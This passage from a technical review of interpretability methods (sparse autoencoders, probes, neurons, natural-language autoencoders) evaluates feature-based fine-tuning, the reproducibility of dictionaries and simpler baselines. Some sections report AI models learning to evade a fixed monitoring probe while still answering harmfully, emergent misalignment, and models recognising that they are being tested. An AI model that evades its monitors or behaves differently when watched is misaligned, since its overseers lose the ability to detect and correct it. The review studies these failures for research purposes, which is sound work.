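Features selected on English also worked well for several European languages, including Russian and French. They did worse on Arabic and Chinese and worst on Amharic, and they transferred better in the larger model. Features selected separately for each language overlapped most in the middle layers and between European languages. Some features therefore seem to represent toxicity across languages, while others are specific to particular languages.

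Anyone using English features on another language still needs some labelled texts in that language to check whether the features work. A few may be enough, because selecting features on a tenth of the data kept about 99 per cent of the performance. The experiments don't compare the features with a trained classifier, although a linear probe is about as easy to build.

### Writing safety examples for missing features

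Safety training data may leave out rare kinds of harmful request. The Qwen Team used features to look for these gaps and fill them, in four steps:

1. Run a seed set of existing safety examples through Qwen3-8B and record which features at layer 30 fire on at least one of them.
2. Have a language model rate how relevant each feature's description is to safety. Among the relevant features, give priority to those that never fired.
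3. Have a language model turn each description into a direct request and several disguised versions, then write a refusal if the request is harmful or a helpful answer if it is harmless.
4. Keep an example only if it activates the intended feature.

The resulting examples activated 99.74 per cent of the target features, far more than the same number of examples from the existing data or from safety prompts generated without features. But such high coverage is almost guaranteed, because the fourth step discards every example that misses its target. It is weak evidence that the examples improve the model.

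To test that, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general instructions plus different amounts of safety data, mostly from WildJailbreak, a public collection. In the table, safety accuracy is 100 minus the average of the two error rates.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75 | 51.9 | 79.0 |
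| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75 | 53.1 | 73.7 |
| 40,000 existing | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25 | 47.5 | 76.1 |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75 | 48.1 | 82.6 |
| 200,000 existing | 24.0% | 19.0% | 78.50 | 47.5 | 82.7 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic without features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00 | 49.0 | 74.5 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic with features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75 | 53.2 | 77.0 |

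Choosing the synthetic examples by feature raised accuracy by nearly 6 points. All of this gain came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 20 to 24 per cent. The stated aim was to make the model refuse rare kinds of harmful request, and these results don't show that it did.

Alibaba Cloud says in its release announcement that the method makes training data about 15 times as efficient. The figure matches the ratio of 120,000 examples to 8,000, though the smaller set scored slightly lower (77.75 against 78.75). The ratio also depends on which larger set one compares with the 8,000 examples. Accuracy was almost the same with 200,000 examples, which by the same reasoning would make the method 25 times as efficient, while 40,000 examples did worse than 8,000.

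The test is probably too small to measure a ratio of 15. All the error rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 prompts of each kind. Each accuracy would then have a standard error of about 2 points, not counting variation between training runs. The ratio also leaves out the 50,000 general instructions. With those included, the total falls from 170,000 examples to 58,000, a factor of about three. The 15-fold reduction comes from one favourable comparison, and I wouldn't expect the same elsewhere.

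### Penalising language features during fine-tuning

As described earlier, the Chinese feature rises before a Qwen model switches to Chinese unprompted. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model only good responses, so it never directly penalises the switch. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, add a penalty on the features of the unwanted language:

L = L_SFT + λ · average of Σₛ max(0, fₛ(x) − αⱼ)

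L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The average covers the training text in every other language j, and the sum covers the features of the unwanted language. fₛ(x) is a feature's score before the SAE sets low scores to zero, and αⱼ is its average score on language j. If a Chinese feature averages −2 on English and scores −0.5 on an English token, the penalty is 1.5, even though the feature is inactive there. Replacing αⱼ with zero would remove the penalty in this example, and it worked less well in practice. In one setting, switching to Russian rose by 58 per cent with αⱼ = 0 but fell by 61 per cent with the averages.

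Deng and colleagues fine-tuned five models on datasets of two sizes and measured how often the models switched to Chinese, Russian and Korean. They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and two alternatives. One adds reinforcement learning that rewards using the right language. The other penalises the probability of tokens in the unwanted language and requires no dictionary. The table gives the percentage of responses that wrongly contain Chinese after training on the smaller dataset.

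| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Language reward | Token penalty | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The feature penalty gave the lowest switching rate in 28 of the 30 combinations of model, language and dataset, and cut switching by more than half in 23. The abstract's claim that it "consistently" cuts switching by more than half is therefore too strong. For Chinese in Qwen3-8B, the cut was 26 to 31 per cent. Switching is also rare to begin with, so on the smaller dataset this means about one fewer faulty response in every 480.

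The penalty worked better when applied to several layers than to one. When applied to a single layer, it generally worked best near the end of the model. Penalising several Chinese features also worked better than penalising one.

General ability hardly changed. Deng and colleagues report scores on seven benchmarks for each of the five models after training on the smaller Chinese dataset. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, 19 of the 35 scores rose, 15 fell and one stayed the same. The largest fall was 2.9 points and the largest rise 4.1, roughly what random variation between runs would produce. The token penalty caused one much larger fall, of 8 points, for Qwen3-8B on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a text.

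*Qwen-Scope* presents the same experiments, and several people worked on both papers, so it doesn't count as a second test. Outsiders could repeat the Gemma and Llama experiments, which used the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries.

### Steering a model to produce bad examples

Language models occasionally get stuck repeating the same text until they reach their length limit. Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because it happens rarely. In the kind of training the Qwen Team used, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt and a reward function scores them. Training then makes the above-average responses more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If one response in a thousand gets stuck and each group has eight responses, fewer than one group in a hundred will include a stuck response.

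The team's solution was to steer the model towards repetition for one response in each group. Suppose seven normal responses each get a reward of 1 and the steered one gets 0. The average is 0.875, so the repetitive response is well below it and training makes such text less likely. If all eight got a reward of 1, none would differ from the average, and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

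To find the features, the team collected responses that had got stuck repeating themselves and compared each feature's strength on the first and last occurrence of the same repeated token, so that differences between words couldn't explain the change. In Qwen3-8B, amplifying the features that strengthened most caused repetition in normal responses, and suppressing them reduced it in responses prone to repetition.

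The features were also active when the model repeated something for good reason, such as the options of a multiple-choice question. The team decided against a penalty like the one for language features because it might have damaged this ability too. The team had also tried steering the model towards better responses, but steering couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent. Poor fluency matters less in an example that the model should learn to avoid.

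On about 10,000 held-out prompts, repetition fell quickly to a very low level in Qwen3-1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly. This shows that adding repetitive examples helps, but not that features are needed to find them. A good comparison would have been similar examples made by a program that repeats a sentence from a normal response until the response reaches the length limit.

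The effects on other abilities were mixed. The table shows the change in score from before reinforcement learning, in percentage points. MGSM is a set of school mathematics problems in several languages.

| Model | IFEval, ordinary | IFEval, with steered examples | MGSM, ordinary | MGSM, with steered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.2 | −1.9 | −0.3 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 | −2.1 | +0.8 | +2.3 |
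| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.3 | −0.7 | +1.1 | +5.8 |

The gains on MGSM may come from fewer solutions getting stuck before reaching an answer. The falls on IFEval are small, but instruction-following tests can include requests to repeat text, so it would be worth checking whether the trained models still do this reliably.

### SHIFT: removing features from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues developed an earlier method for changing what a classifier relies on. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, as it processed professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do equally well by learning either profession or gender.

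Their method, SHIFT, uses gradients to find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on this data. A person then reads the texts that activate each feature and removes the features they judge irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues removed 55 of the 67 features they found with gradients. They tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

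| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing the 55 neurons most tied to gender | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Removing the 55 features most tied to gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

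The goal is an accuracy near 50 per cent on gender, which means the classifier's answers no longer reveal gender. SHIFT nearly achieved this without any balanced training data. The methods in the fourth and fifth rows used gender labels on balanced data and still did no better than human judgement. Marks and colleagues say the method works without knowing the unwanted signal in advance. The procedure doesn't require that knowledge, but the people judging these features presumably knew that gender was the problem, which makes it easier to spot.

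Later papers have repeated SHIFT in modified forms. *SAEBench* (2025) automates it and scores a dictionary by

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where the three accuracies are those of the edited classifier, the original and one trained on the right labels. Marks and colleagues' results without further training would give (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that removing features also improved a biased classifier on Gemma 2 2B. It used a language model instead of a person to filter the features, and the scores with and without this filter had a correlation of 0.81. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) went back to the biographies and found, as Marks and colleagues had, that removing features gave most of the improvement.

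This makes SHIFT the best replicated method in this section. But the automated versions select features using information about the unwanted signal, so they test whether a dictionary separates gender from profession, not whether a person could discover an unknown problem by reading features.

### Blocking directions during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is intended to stop a model from learning to use a concept, whereas SHIFT edits the model after training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how the researcher chooses labelled concept directions and removes them from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. For one direction, this is the directional ablation described earlier.

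The rest of the model receives only the edited activation, so changing the original along that direction doesn't affect the loss. The gradient in that direction is therefore zero, and training doesn't push the earlier layers to write more of the concept. But the edit also hides any useful information the direction carried. The 2026 paper proposes editing the weight gradients instead, which leaves the concept available to the model.

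*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by a separate group, used CAFT to try to remove the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model, by blocking the average difference in activations at the middle layer. This weakened the traces somewhat, but substantial ones remained in every model. CAFT was designed to change how a model generalises from its training data, not to remove these traces. The edit also covered only one layer, so later layers could still have learned to write along the same direction.

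Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise features instead of removing them, and they test this on emergent misalignment. They first fine-tune a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on bad advice and find the features that changed most. They keep those that cause misaligned answers when added to the original model and reduce them when subtracted from the misaligned copy. They then fine-tune the original model again with an extra loss. For features that rise with misalignment, the loss at each token is

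Σₖ max(0, fₖ(tuned) − fₖ(original))²,

and for features that fall, the two strengths swap places. If a harmful feature goes from 1 to 3, the penalty is 4. If it goes from 3 to 1, there is no penalty.

The method, using features selected on bad financial advice, reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93 per cent across six kinds of harmful training data. Incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.1 per cent. That task was to give bad advice, so the model had to keep one harmful behaviour without spreading it to other subjects. These are Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own results, but they have released the Llama features, so others can test the method without repeating the search.

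Subtracting a harmful direction during training can increase the behaviour it is meant to prevent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a misalignment persona throughout fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24 to 51 per cent. A random direction of the same size lowered it. The result comes from one 7B model, with a single run per condition.

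A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model fits the training data best when its activation has a component of 2 along the persona direction. If the researcher subtracts 3 throughout training, the model learns to produce 5 to compensate. When the steering stops, the component is 5 instead of 2. Adding 2 during training would have the reverse effect, because the model would not need to learn the component. Removing the direction leaves the component at zero whatever the model produces, so there is nothing to compensate for.

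### When training weakens the detector

If a model can lower a feature's score without changing its behaviour, training against the feature may only make the behaviour harder to detect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this by penalising a model whenever a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, detects harmful or dishonest text. The loss is max(0, 1 + z), where z is the probe's score and is positive on unwanted text. Lowering z from 2 to −1 reduces the loss from 3 to 0, whether or not the text has improved.

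With a fixed probe, the models soon learned to avoid detection while still giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept refitting the probe on the current model's activations, harmful answers fell considerably, and the models kept at least 95 per cent of their general ability. The models still rarely refused, and one answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish.

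A feature from a released dictionary works like a fixed probe, because its encoder stays the same while the model changes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw a similar failure when they trained for longer. Misalignment returned despite the penalty, and their tests suggest the model had started using other features or layers. In the language experiments, the models switched languages less often, so the penalty did more than make switches harder to detect. But the Chinese feature may have become less reliable at predicting the remaining switches. Comparing how much it rises before a switch in models trained with and without the penalty would test this.

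In the probe experiments, the unwanted property remained in the activations after training, and a new probe detected it about as well as a probe on the original model had. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that new probes reached high accuracy after training. In that study, the original probes stayed reliable when the model was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but partly failed when the probe penalty was added to ordinary fine-tuning.

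Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which are easy to get for toxic text or a change of language but much harder to get for a behaviour that developers have never knowingly observed, such as a hidden goal. For behaviours of that kind, it is safer to leave the features used for monitoring out of the training loss.

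## How reliable the dictionaries are, and what simpler methods achieve

These uses all assume that a feature in a released dictionary reflects something in the model. But a dictionary's training starts from random numbers, and different ones might lead to different features. Someone could still steer with a feature that appears in only one training run, because adding a vector changes the model's output wherever the vector came from. But it would be wrong to call such a feature one of the units the model computes with.

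### Do two training runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data with different random seeds and got substantially different features, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. That paper, from October 2026, tests whether more data makes features more reproducible. For Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, it compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

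The comparison pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity. It does this once for the encoder rows and once for the decoder directions. A feature has a counterpart if both pairings give it the same partner. It counts as shared if both similarities are also above 0.7. A feature whose partner is the same both times, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.6, therefore has a counterpart but isn't shared. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

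| SAE | Training tokens | Features with a counterpart | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A counterpart is a weak form of agreement. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature's label was about cancer and medical research, and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both labels described comparative adjectives. The higher figures for ReLU dictionaries are hard to compare with the others because ReLU dictionaries can be much less sparse; one had about 1,300 features active on each token.

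Even the shared figures probably overstate how well two independent runs would agree. The paper gives the feature numbers for three matched pairs, and in two of them both features have the same number (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). If the runs had started from different random values, matched features would have the same number in fewer than one in 16,000 pairs. The runs therefore seem to have had the same starting values, and features that moved little during training would match for that reason alone. A second run on 500 million tokens with a different seed would show how much agreement to expect when data is plentiful.

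None of this is visible in the standard scores. In one ReLU setting, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved 99.3 per cent of the model's predictive performance, compared with 99.5 per cent for the reference. Some of the small public releases described earlier were trained on only about 20 million tokens, so their good reconstructions are weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

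More data can't always solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that the features converge as data grows, but it assumes that there is a single best dictionary, ignoring the order of its features. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a vector that can point anywhere in a plane, like the hand of a clock. An SAE with three features 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every such vector with at most two features active. If you rotate all three by 60 degrees, the new dictionary works equally well, but none of its features has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any of the old ones. Which dictionary the SAE learns therefore depends on the random seed, however much data there is.

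Some SAE researchers have answered the worry about seeds along these lines. The same paper cites Lan and colleagues, who found that the spaces covered by different SAEs' features are similar even across language models, and Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small groups of directions that do reappear. In the example, the plane is reproducible even though the three features aren't. Anyone making a claim about a single feature should therefore look for it in a second dictionary for the same layer and, if it isn't there, check whether several features together cover the same directions.

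### How far partly random dictionaries get

Reproducible features could still be the wrong ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20 to match the data.

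When every direction was equally common, the Top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a similarity above 0.8 with any feature. Since Top-k succeeded, the data contained enough information to find the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that Top-k's hard limit on active features allows fewer alternative solutions.

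In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but Top-k recovered only 43 per cent of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. If real dictionaries have the same bias, their features for rare behaviours are the least trustworthy. However, the artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text.

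The true features in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that keep some parameters at or near their random starting values. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay random throughout training. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can change but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder rows stay random, and training changes only the thresholds and the decoder.

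| Measure | No skill | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature (BatchTopK) | 0.50 | 0.70 | within 0.07 of trained | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact (BatchTopK) | 0.50 | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs. This is fair for the soft-frozen decoder, but that version isn't very random. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which leaves plenty of room to learn. The encoder in this version also trains freely. The fully frozen versions do clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

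The raw scores on the editing test also make the frozen decoder look closer to the trained SAE than it is. The test tries to change a city's country, such as moving Paris to Japan, while leaving its language unchanged, then averages the success rates for the two aims. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails at the first aim and succeeds at the second. The frozen decoder's improvement over that baseline is roughly a third to a half of the trained SAE's.

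The results on labels need similar care. Automatic labels predicted the activity of trained BatchTopK features with 90 per cent accuracy and that of soft-frozen ones with 88 per cent. A label's score depends only on the encoder, so freezing the decoder was unlikely to affect it much. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant test, and only about 30 per cent of the features in that version scored above 0.7.

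The concept test does support the paper's case, because a random encoder scored within 0.05 of a trained one. Among tens of thousands of features, some will track a given concept by chance. A researcher who finds a feature that detects sycophancy 65 per cent of the time should compare it with the best feature from a random encoder.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE show that it clearly beats the frozen versions, and they plan to publish their code and trained SAEs. Two of them, Galichin and Dontsov, also worked on the study of reasoning features described earlier.

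### What SAEBench measures

Several of these measures come from SAEBench, now the standard set of tests for comparing dictionaries. It has eight parts:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Sparse probing | How well one feature, or a few, can detect a concept chosen in advance |
| Absorption | How often other features take over part of a concept's main feature |
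| Automated interpretability | Whether a feature's label predicts where it is active |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant signal, as in SHIFT |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the features for one class affects only that class |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact about an entity and leaves the others alone |
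| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject and keeps the rest |

The last four evaluations are closer to practical tasks than the first four, but a dictionary's scores on them give little evidence of whether a simpler method would have done better. The RAVEL and unlearning evaluations currently run only on Gemma models.

Different tests can favour different dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares training on randomly chosen activations with training on activations chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. The varied selection gave better label scores in 79 per cent of comparisons, but generally worse reconstructions. Its activations were also unusual, with average norms up to 29 per cent larger in Gemma 2 2B. Choosing a dictionary by its label scores would therefore tend to favour one trained on untypical activations.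 On several of the tests, SAEs trained on much less data sometimes beat the reference SAE.

Newer SAEs have steadily improved reconstruction loss, but the forum post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that this loss may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. The weak correlation between interpretability and steering mentioned earlier also suggests that a dictionary's score on one measure may not predict how well it works for another purpose. I would use SAEBench to rule out bad dictionaries and then test the remaining ones on the task itself.

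### Linear probes

For detecting a known concept, the obvious alternative is a linear probe, which gives each activation x a score

z = w · x + b

and learns w and b from labelled examples. An SAE calculates its feature strengths from the same x, so they can't contain information that x lacks. They may contain less, because the reconstruction error is missing.

An SAE could still help when labelled examples are scarce. An activation of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so a probe trained on 20 prompts can fit even random labels. If the dictionary has a feature for the concept, choosing that feature should work better than learning 2,304 weights from 20 examples.

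Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on many classification datasets and under conditions that make probing difficult. SAE probes sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but someone choosing a method can't know in advance which datasets those will be. The researchers therefore also tested whether adding SAE probes to a combination of other methods improved it, as it should if SAE probes catch errors that the others miss. They found no way of adding them that consistently helped. The results were much more negative than those in the team's earlier post on the subject.

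Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a similar experience in 2025, when they tried to use SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They included prompts unlike the ones in the training data, which is a realistic test because people who misuse a model won't keep to the developers' examples. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team called "actually really good and cheap", although one might expect a feature for harmful intent to generalise better than a probe fitted to particular prompts.

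Developers use probes on their largest models too. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used one to estimate how often Claude Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested, and got figures between 8 and 17 per cent. The same article points out that a probe's reliability depends on the contexts in its training examples. A model might represent cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as a metaphor along different directions, and a probe trained only on examples of cats as pets could miss the others.

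### Why Google DeepMind changed its priorities

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment" because of this result and parallel work. Yet Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and Conmy and McDougall worked on both projects.

The decisions are compatible. Fundamental research here means looking for better ways to train SAEs, on the expectation that better SAEs will be more useful, and the probing results weakened that expectation. Gemma Scope 2 mostly applied existing training methods to newer models, and much of it consists of transcoders and crosscoders, which researchers use to trace a computation through the model, something a probe can't do. A public release also has a different justification from a research programme, because once one company has paid for the training, outsiders can look for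 uses that its own team didn't find.

### When nobody knows what to look for

A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept. Defenders of dictionaries argue that dictionaries have the advantage of finding concepts nobody had in mind. The studies of fine-tuning provide the best examples, such as OpenAI's toxic persona feature and the separate refusal features for harmful requests and stereotypes in Gemma 2 2B.

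These cases show that dictionaries can suggest good hypotheses, but not that other methods would have missed them. When researchers have compared dictionaries with other methods, the dictionaries' advantage has often shrunk. The GPT-5 agent identified most narrow fine-tuning without a dictionary, and a one-line prefill beat the SAE in two of the three secret-keeping settings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also covers two tasks of this kind, finding spurious correlations and spotting faulty datasets. Simple baselines did about as well as SAEs on both, although SAEs had looked promising at first.

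The argument is strongest for broad training. To test it directly, researchers could give two groups of auditors the same model and the same number of hours, give one group a dictionary and the other every tool except a dictionary, and count the unexpected behaviours each group finds and confirms.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can also do without a trained dictionary by going back to the model's own neurons. An MLP's output is exactly

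m = Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is a fixed vector from the model's weights. The sum has no reconstruction error, so a graph made of neurons doesn't need the MLP error nodes that block tracing through transcoders. Nor do neurons depend on the seed of an auxiliary model.

Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, found that about 100 neurons are enough to control how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. This is evidence against the old objection that a behaviour would involve too many neurons to follow. On prompts like the Dallas one, they found small groups of neurons that handle single steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering these groups changed the model's answer.

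People who want to try this can start from existing labels. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) released descriptions of every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, along with the weights of the 8B model that wrote them. By automatic measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

### Do most neurons have one main role?

The other objection to neurons is that they are polysemantic. In January 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues called this widespread in *NeuronScope* and proposed using several AI agents to describe such neurons. In October, Cammarata, who had helped to establish the opposite view and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that polysemanticity is mostly an illusion.

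In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative end of a neuron's range. He attributes most apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an early image model, a neuron known for responding to both cats and cars turned out to respond to V shapes. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

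In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The blog thezvi warns against comparing that figure directly with the later 90 per cent, because the models and tools differ. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL itself. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That share depends on what counts as one meaning, and Cammarata says it changes with how far one looks into weak activations. For example, the strong activations of a "Titanic" neuron are about the ship, but its weak ones bring in other voyages and steam engines.

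Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to this looseness. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that knowing what each neuron mostly does would give a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to something harmful when combined with another.

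Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* and published a public, browsable atlas of its neurons. Deleting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert layers on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent, so the model relies mostly on its strongest activations. Descriptions written by AI agents distinguished passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test has the weakness described earlier for feature labels, since random text rarely includes near misses. In a harder test, replacing neurons' activations with values predicted from their descriptions undid 73 per cent of the restorable damage from deleting them. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

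How many meanings a neuron seems to have depends on whether one looks at when it is active or at what it promotes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for a question about the Gospels and for one about password-cracking software. Someone reading only those texts would call it polysemantic, but in both cases it promotes the word "John", for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a program called John the Ripper. Choi and colleagues' label for this neuron doesn't mention "John", because it describes only when the neuron is active.

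They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because it would still hold if a neuron had unrelated effects on different prompts.

Shone and Dunlap, whose work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also tested neurons on practical tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. So neurons seem to have much the same strengths as dictionaries and to fall short of trained classifiers in the same way, but they need no extra training.

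Neurons describe what the MLPs do, so they are an alternative to transcoders but not to every dictionary. A researcher who wants to break the residual stream into parts still needs a dictionary, a probe or some other way of choosing directions. The 2.9 per cent rise in loss is an average, so weak activations could still matter for a rare behaviour.

### Putting activations into words

Features and neurons both give people a list of labelled parts to interpret. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produces ordinary text instead. One model turns an activation x into a written description, and another produces a reconstruction x̂ from the description alone. If x̂ is close to x, the text must have carried much of the information in x. Neuronpedia now includes natural language autoencoders, so people can try the method without training one themselves.

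A description can express relations that a list of features can't, such as who did what to whom. But the method can also add details that aren't in the activation. Suppose the activation represents a visit to a museum in France, and the description is "a student visits a French museum in 1998". If the student and the year don't affect the second model's output, x̂ will be just as close to x with them as without them. A small reconstruction error therefore supports the description as a whole, but not each claim in it.

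One way to check a claim in a description of an activation is to remove the claim and rebuild the activation from the rest. If removing "French" makes the error much larger and removing "1998" changes nothing, the check supports only "French". It tests what the activation contains, not whether the model uses it.
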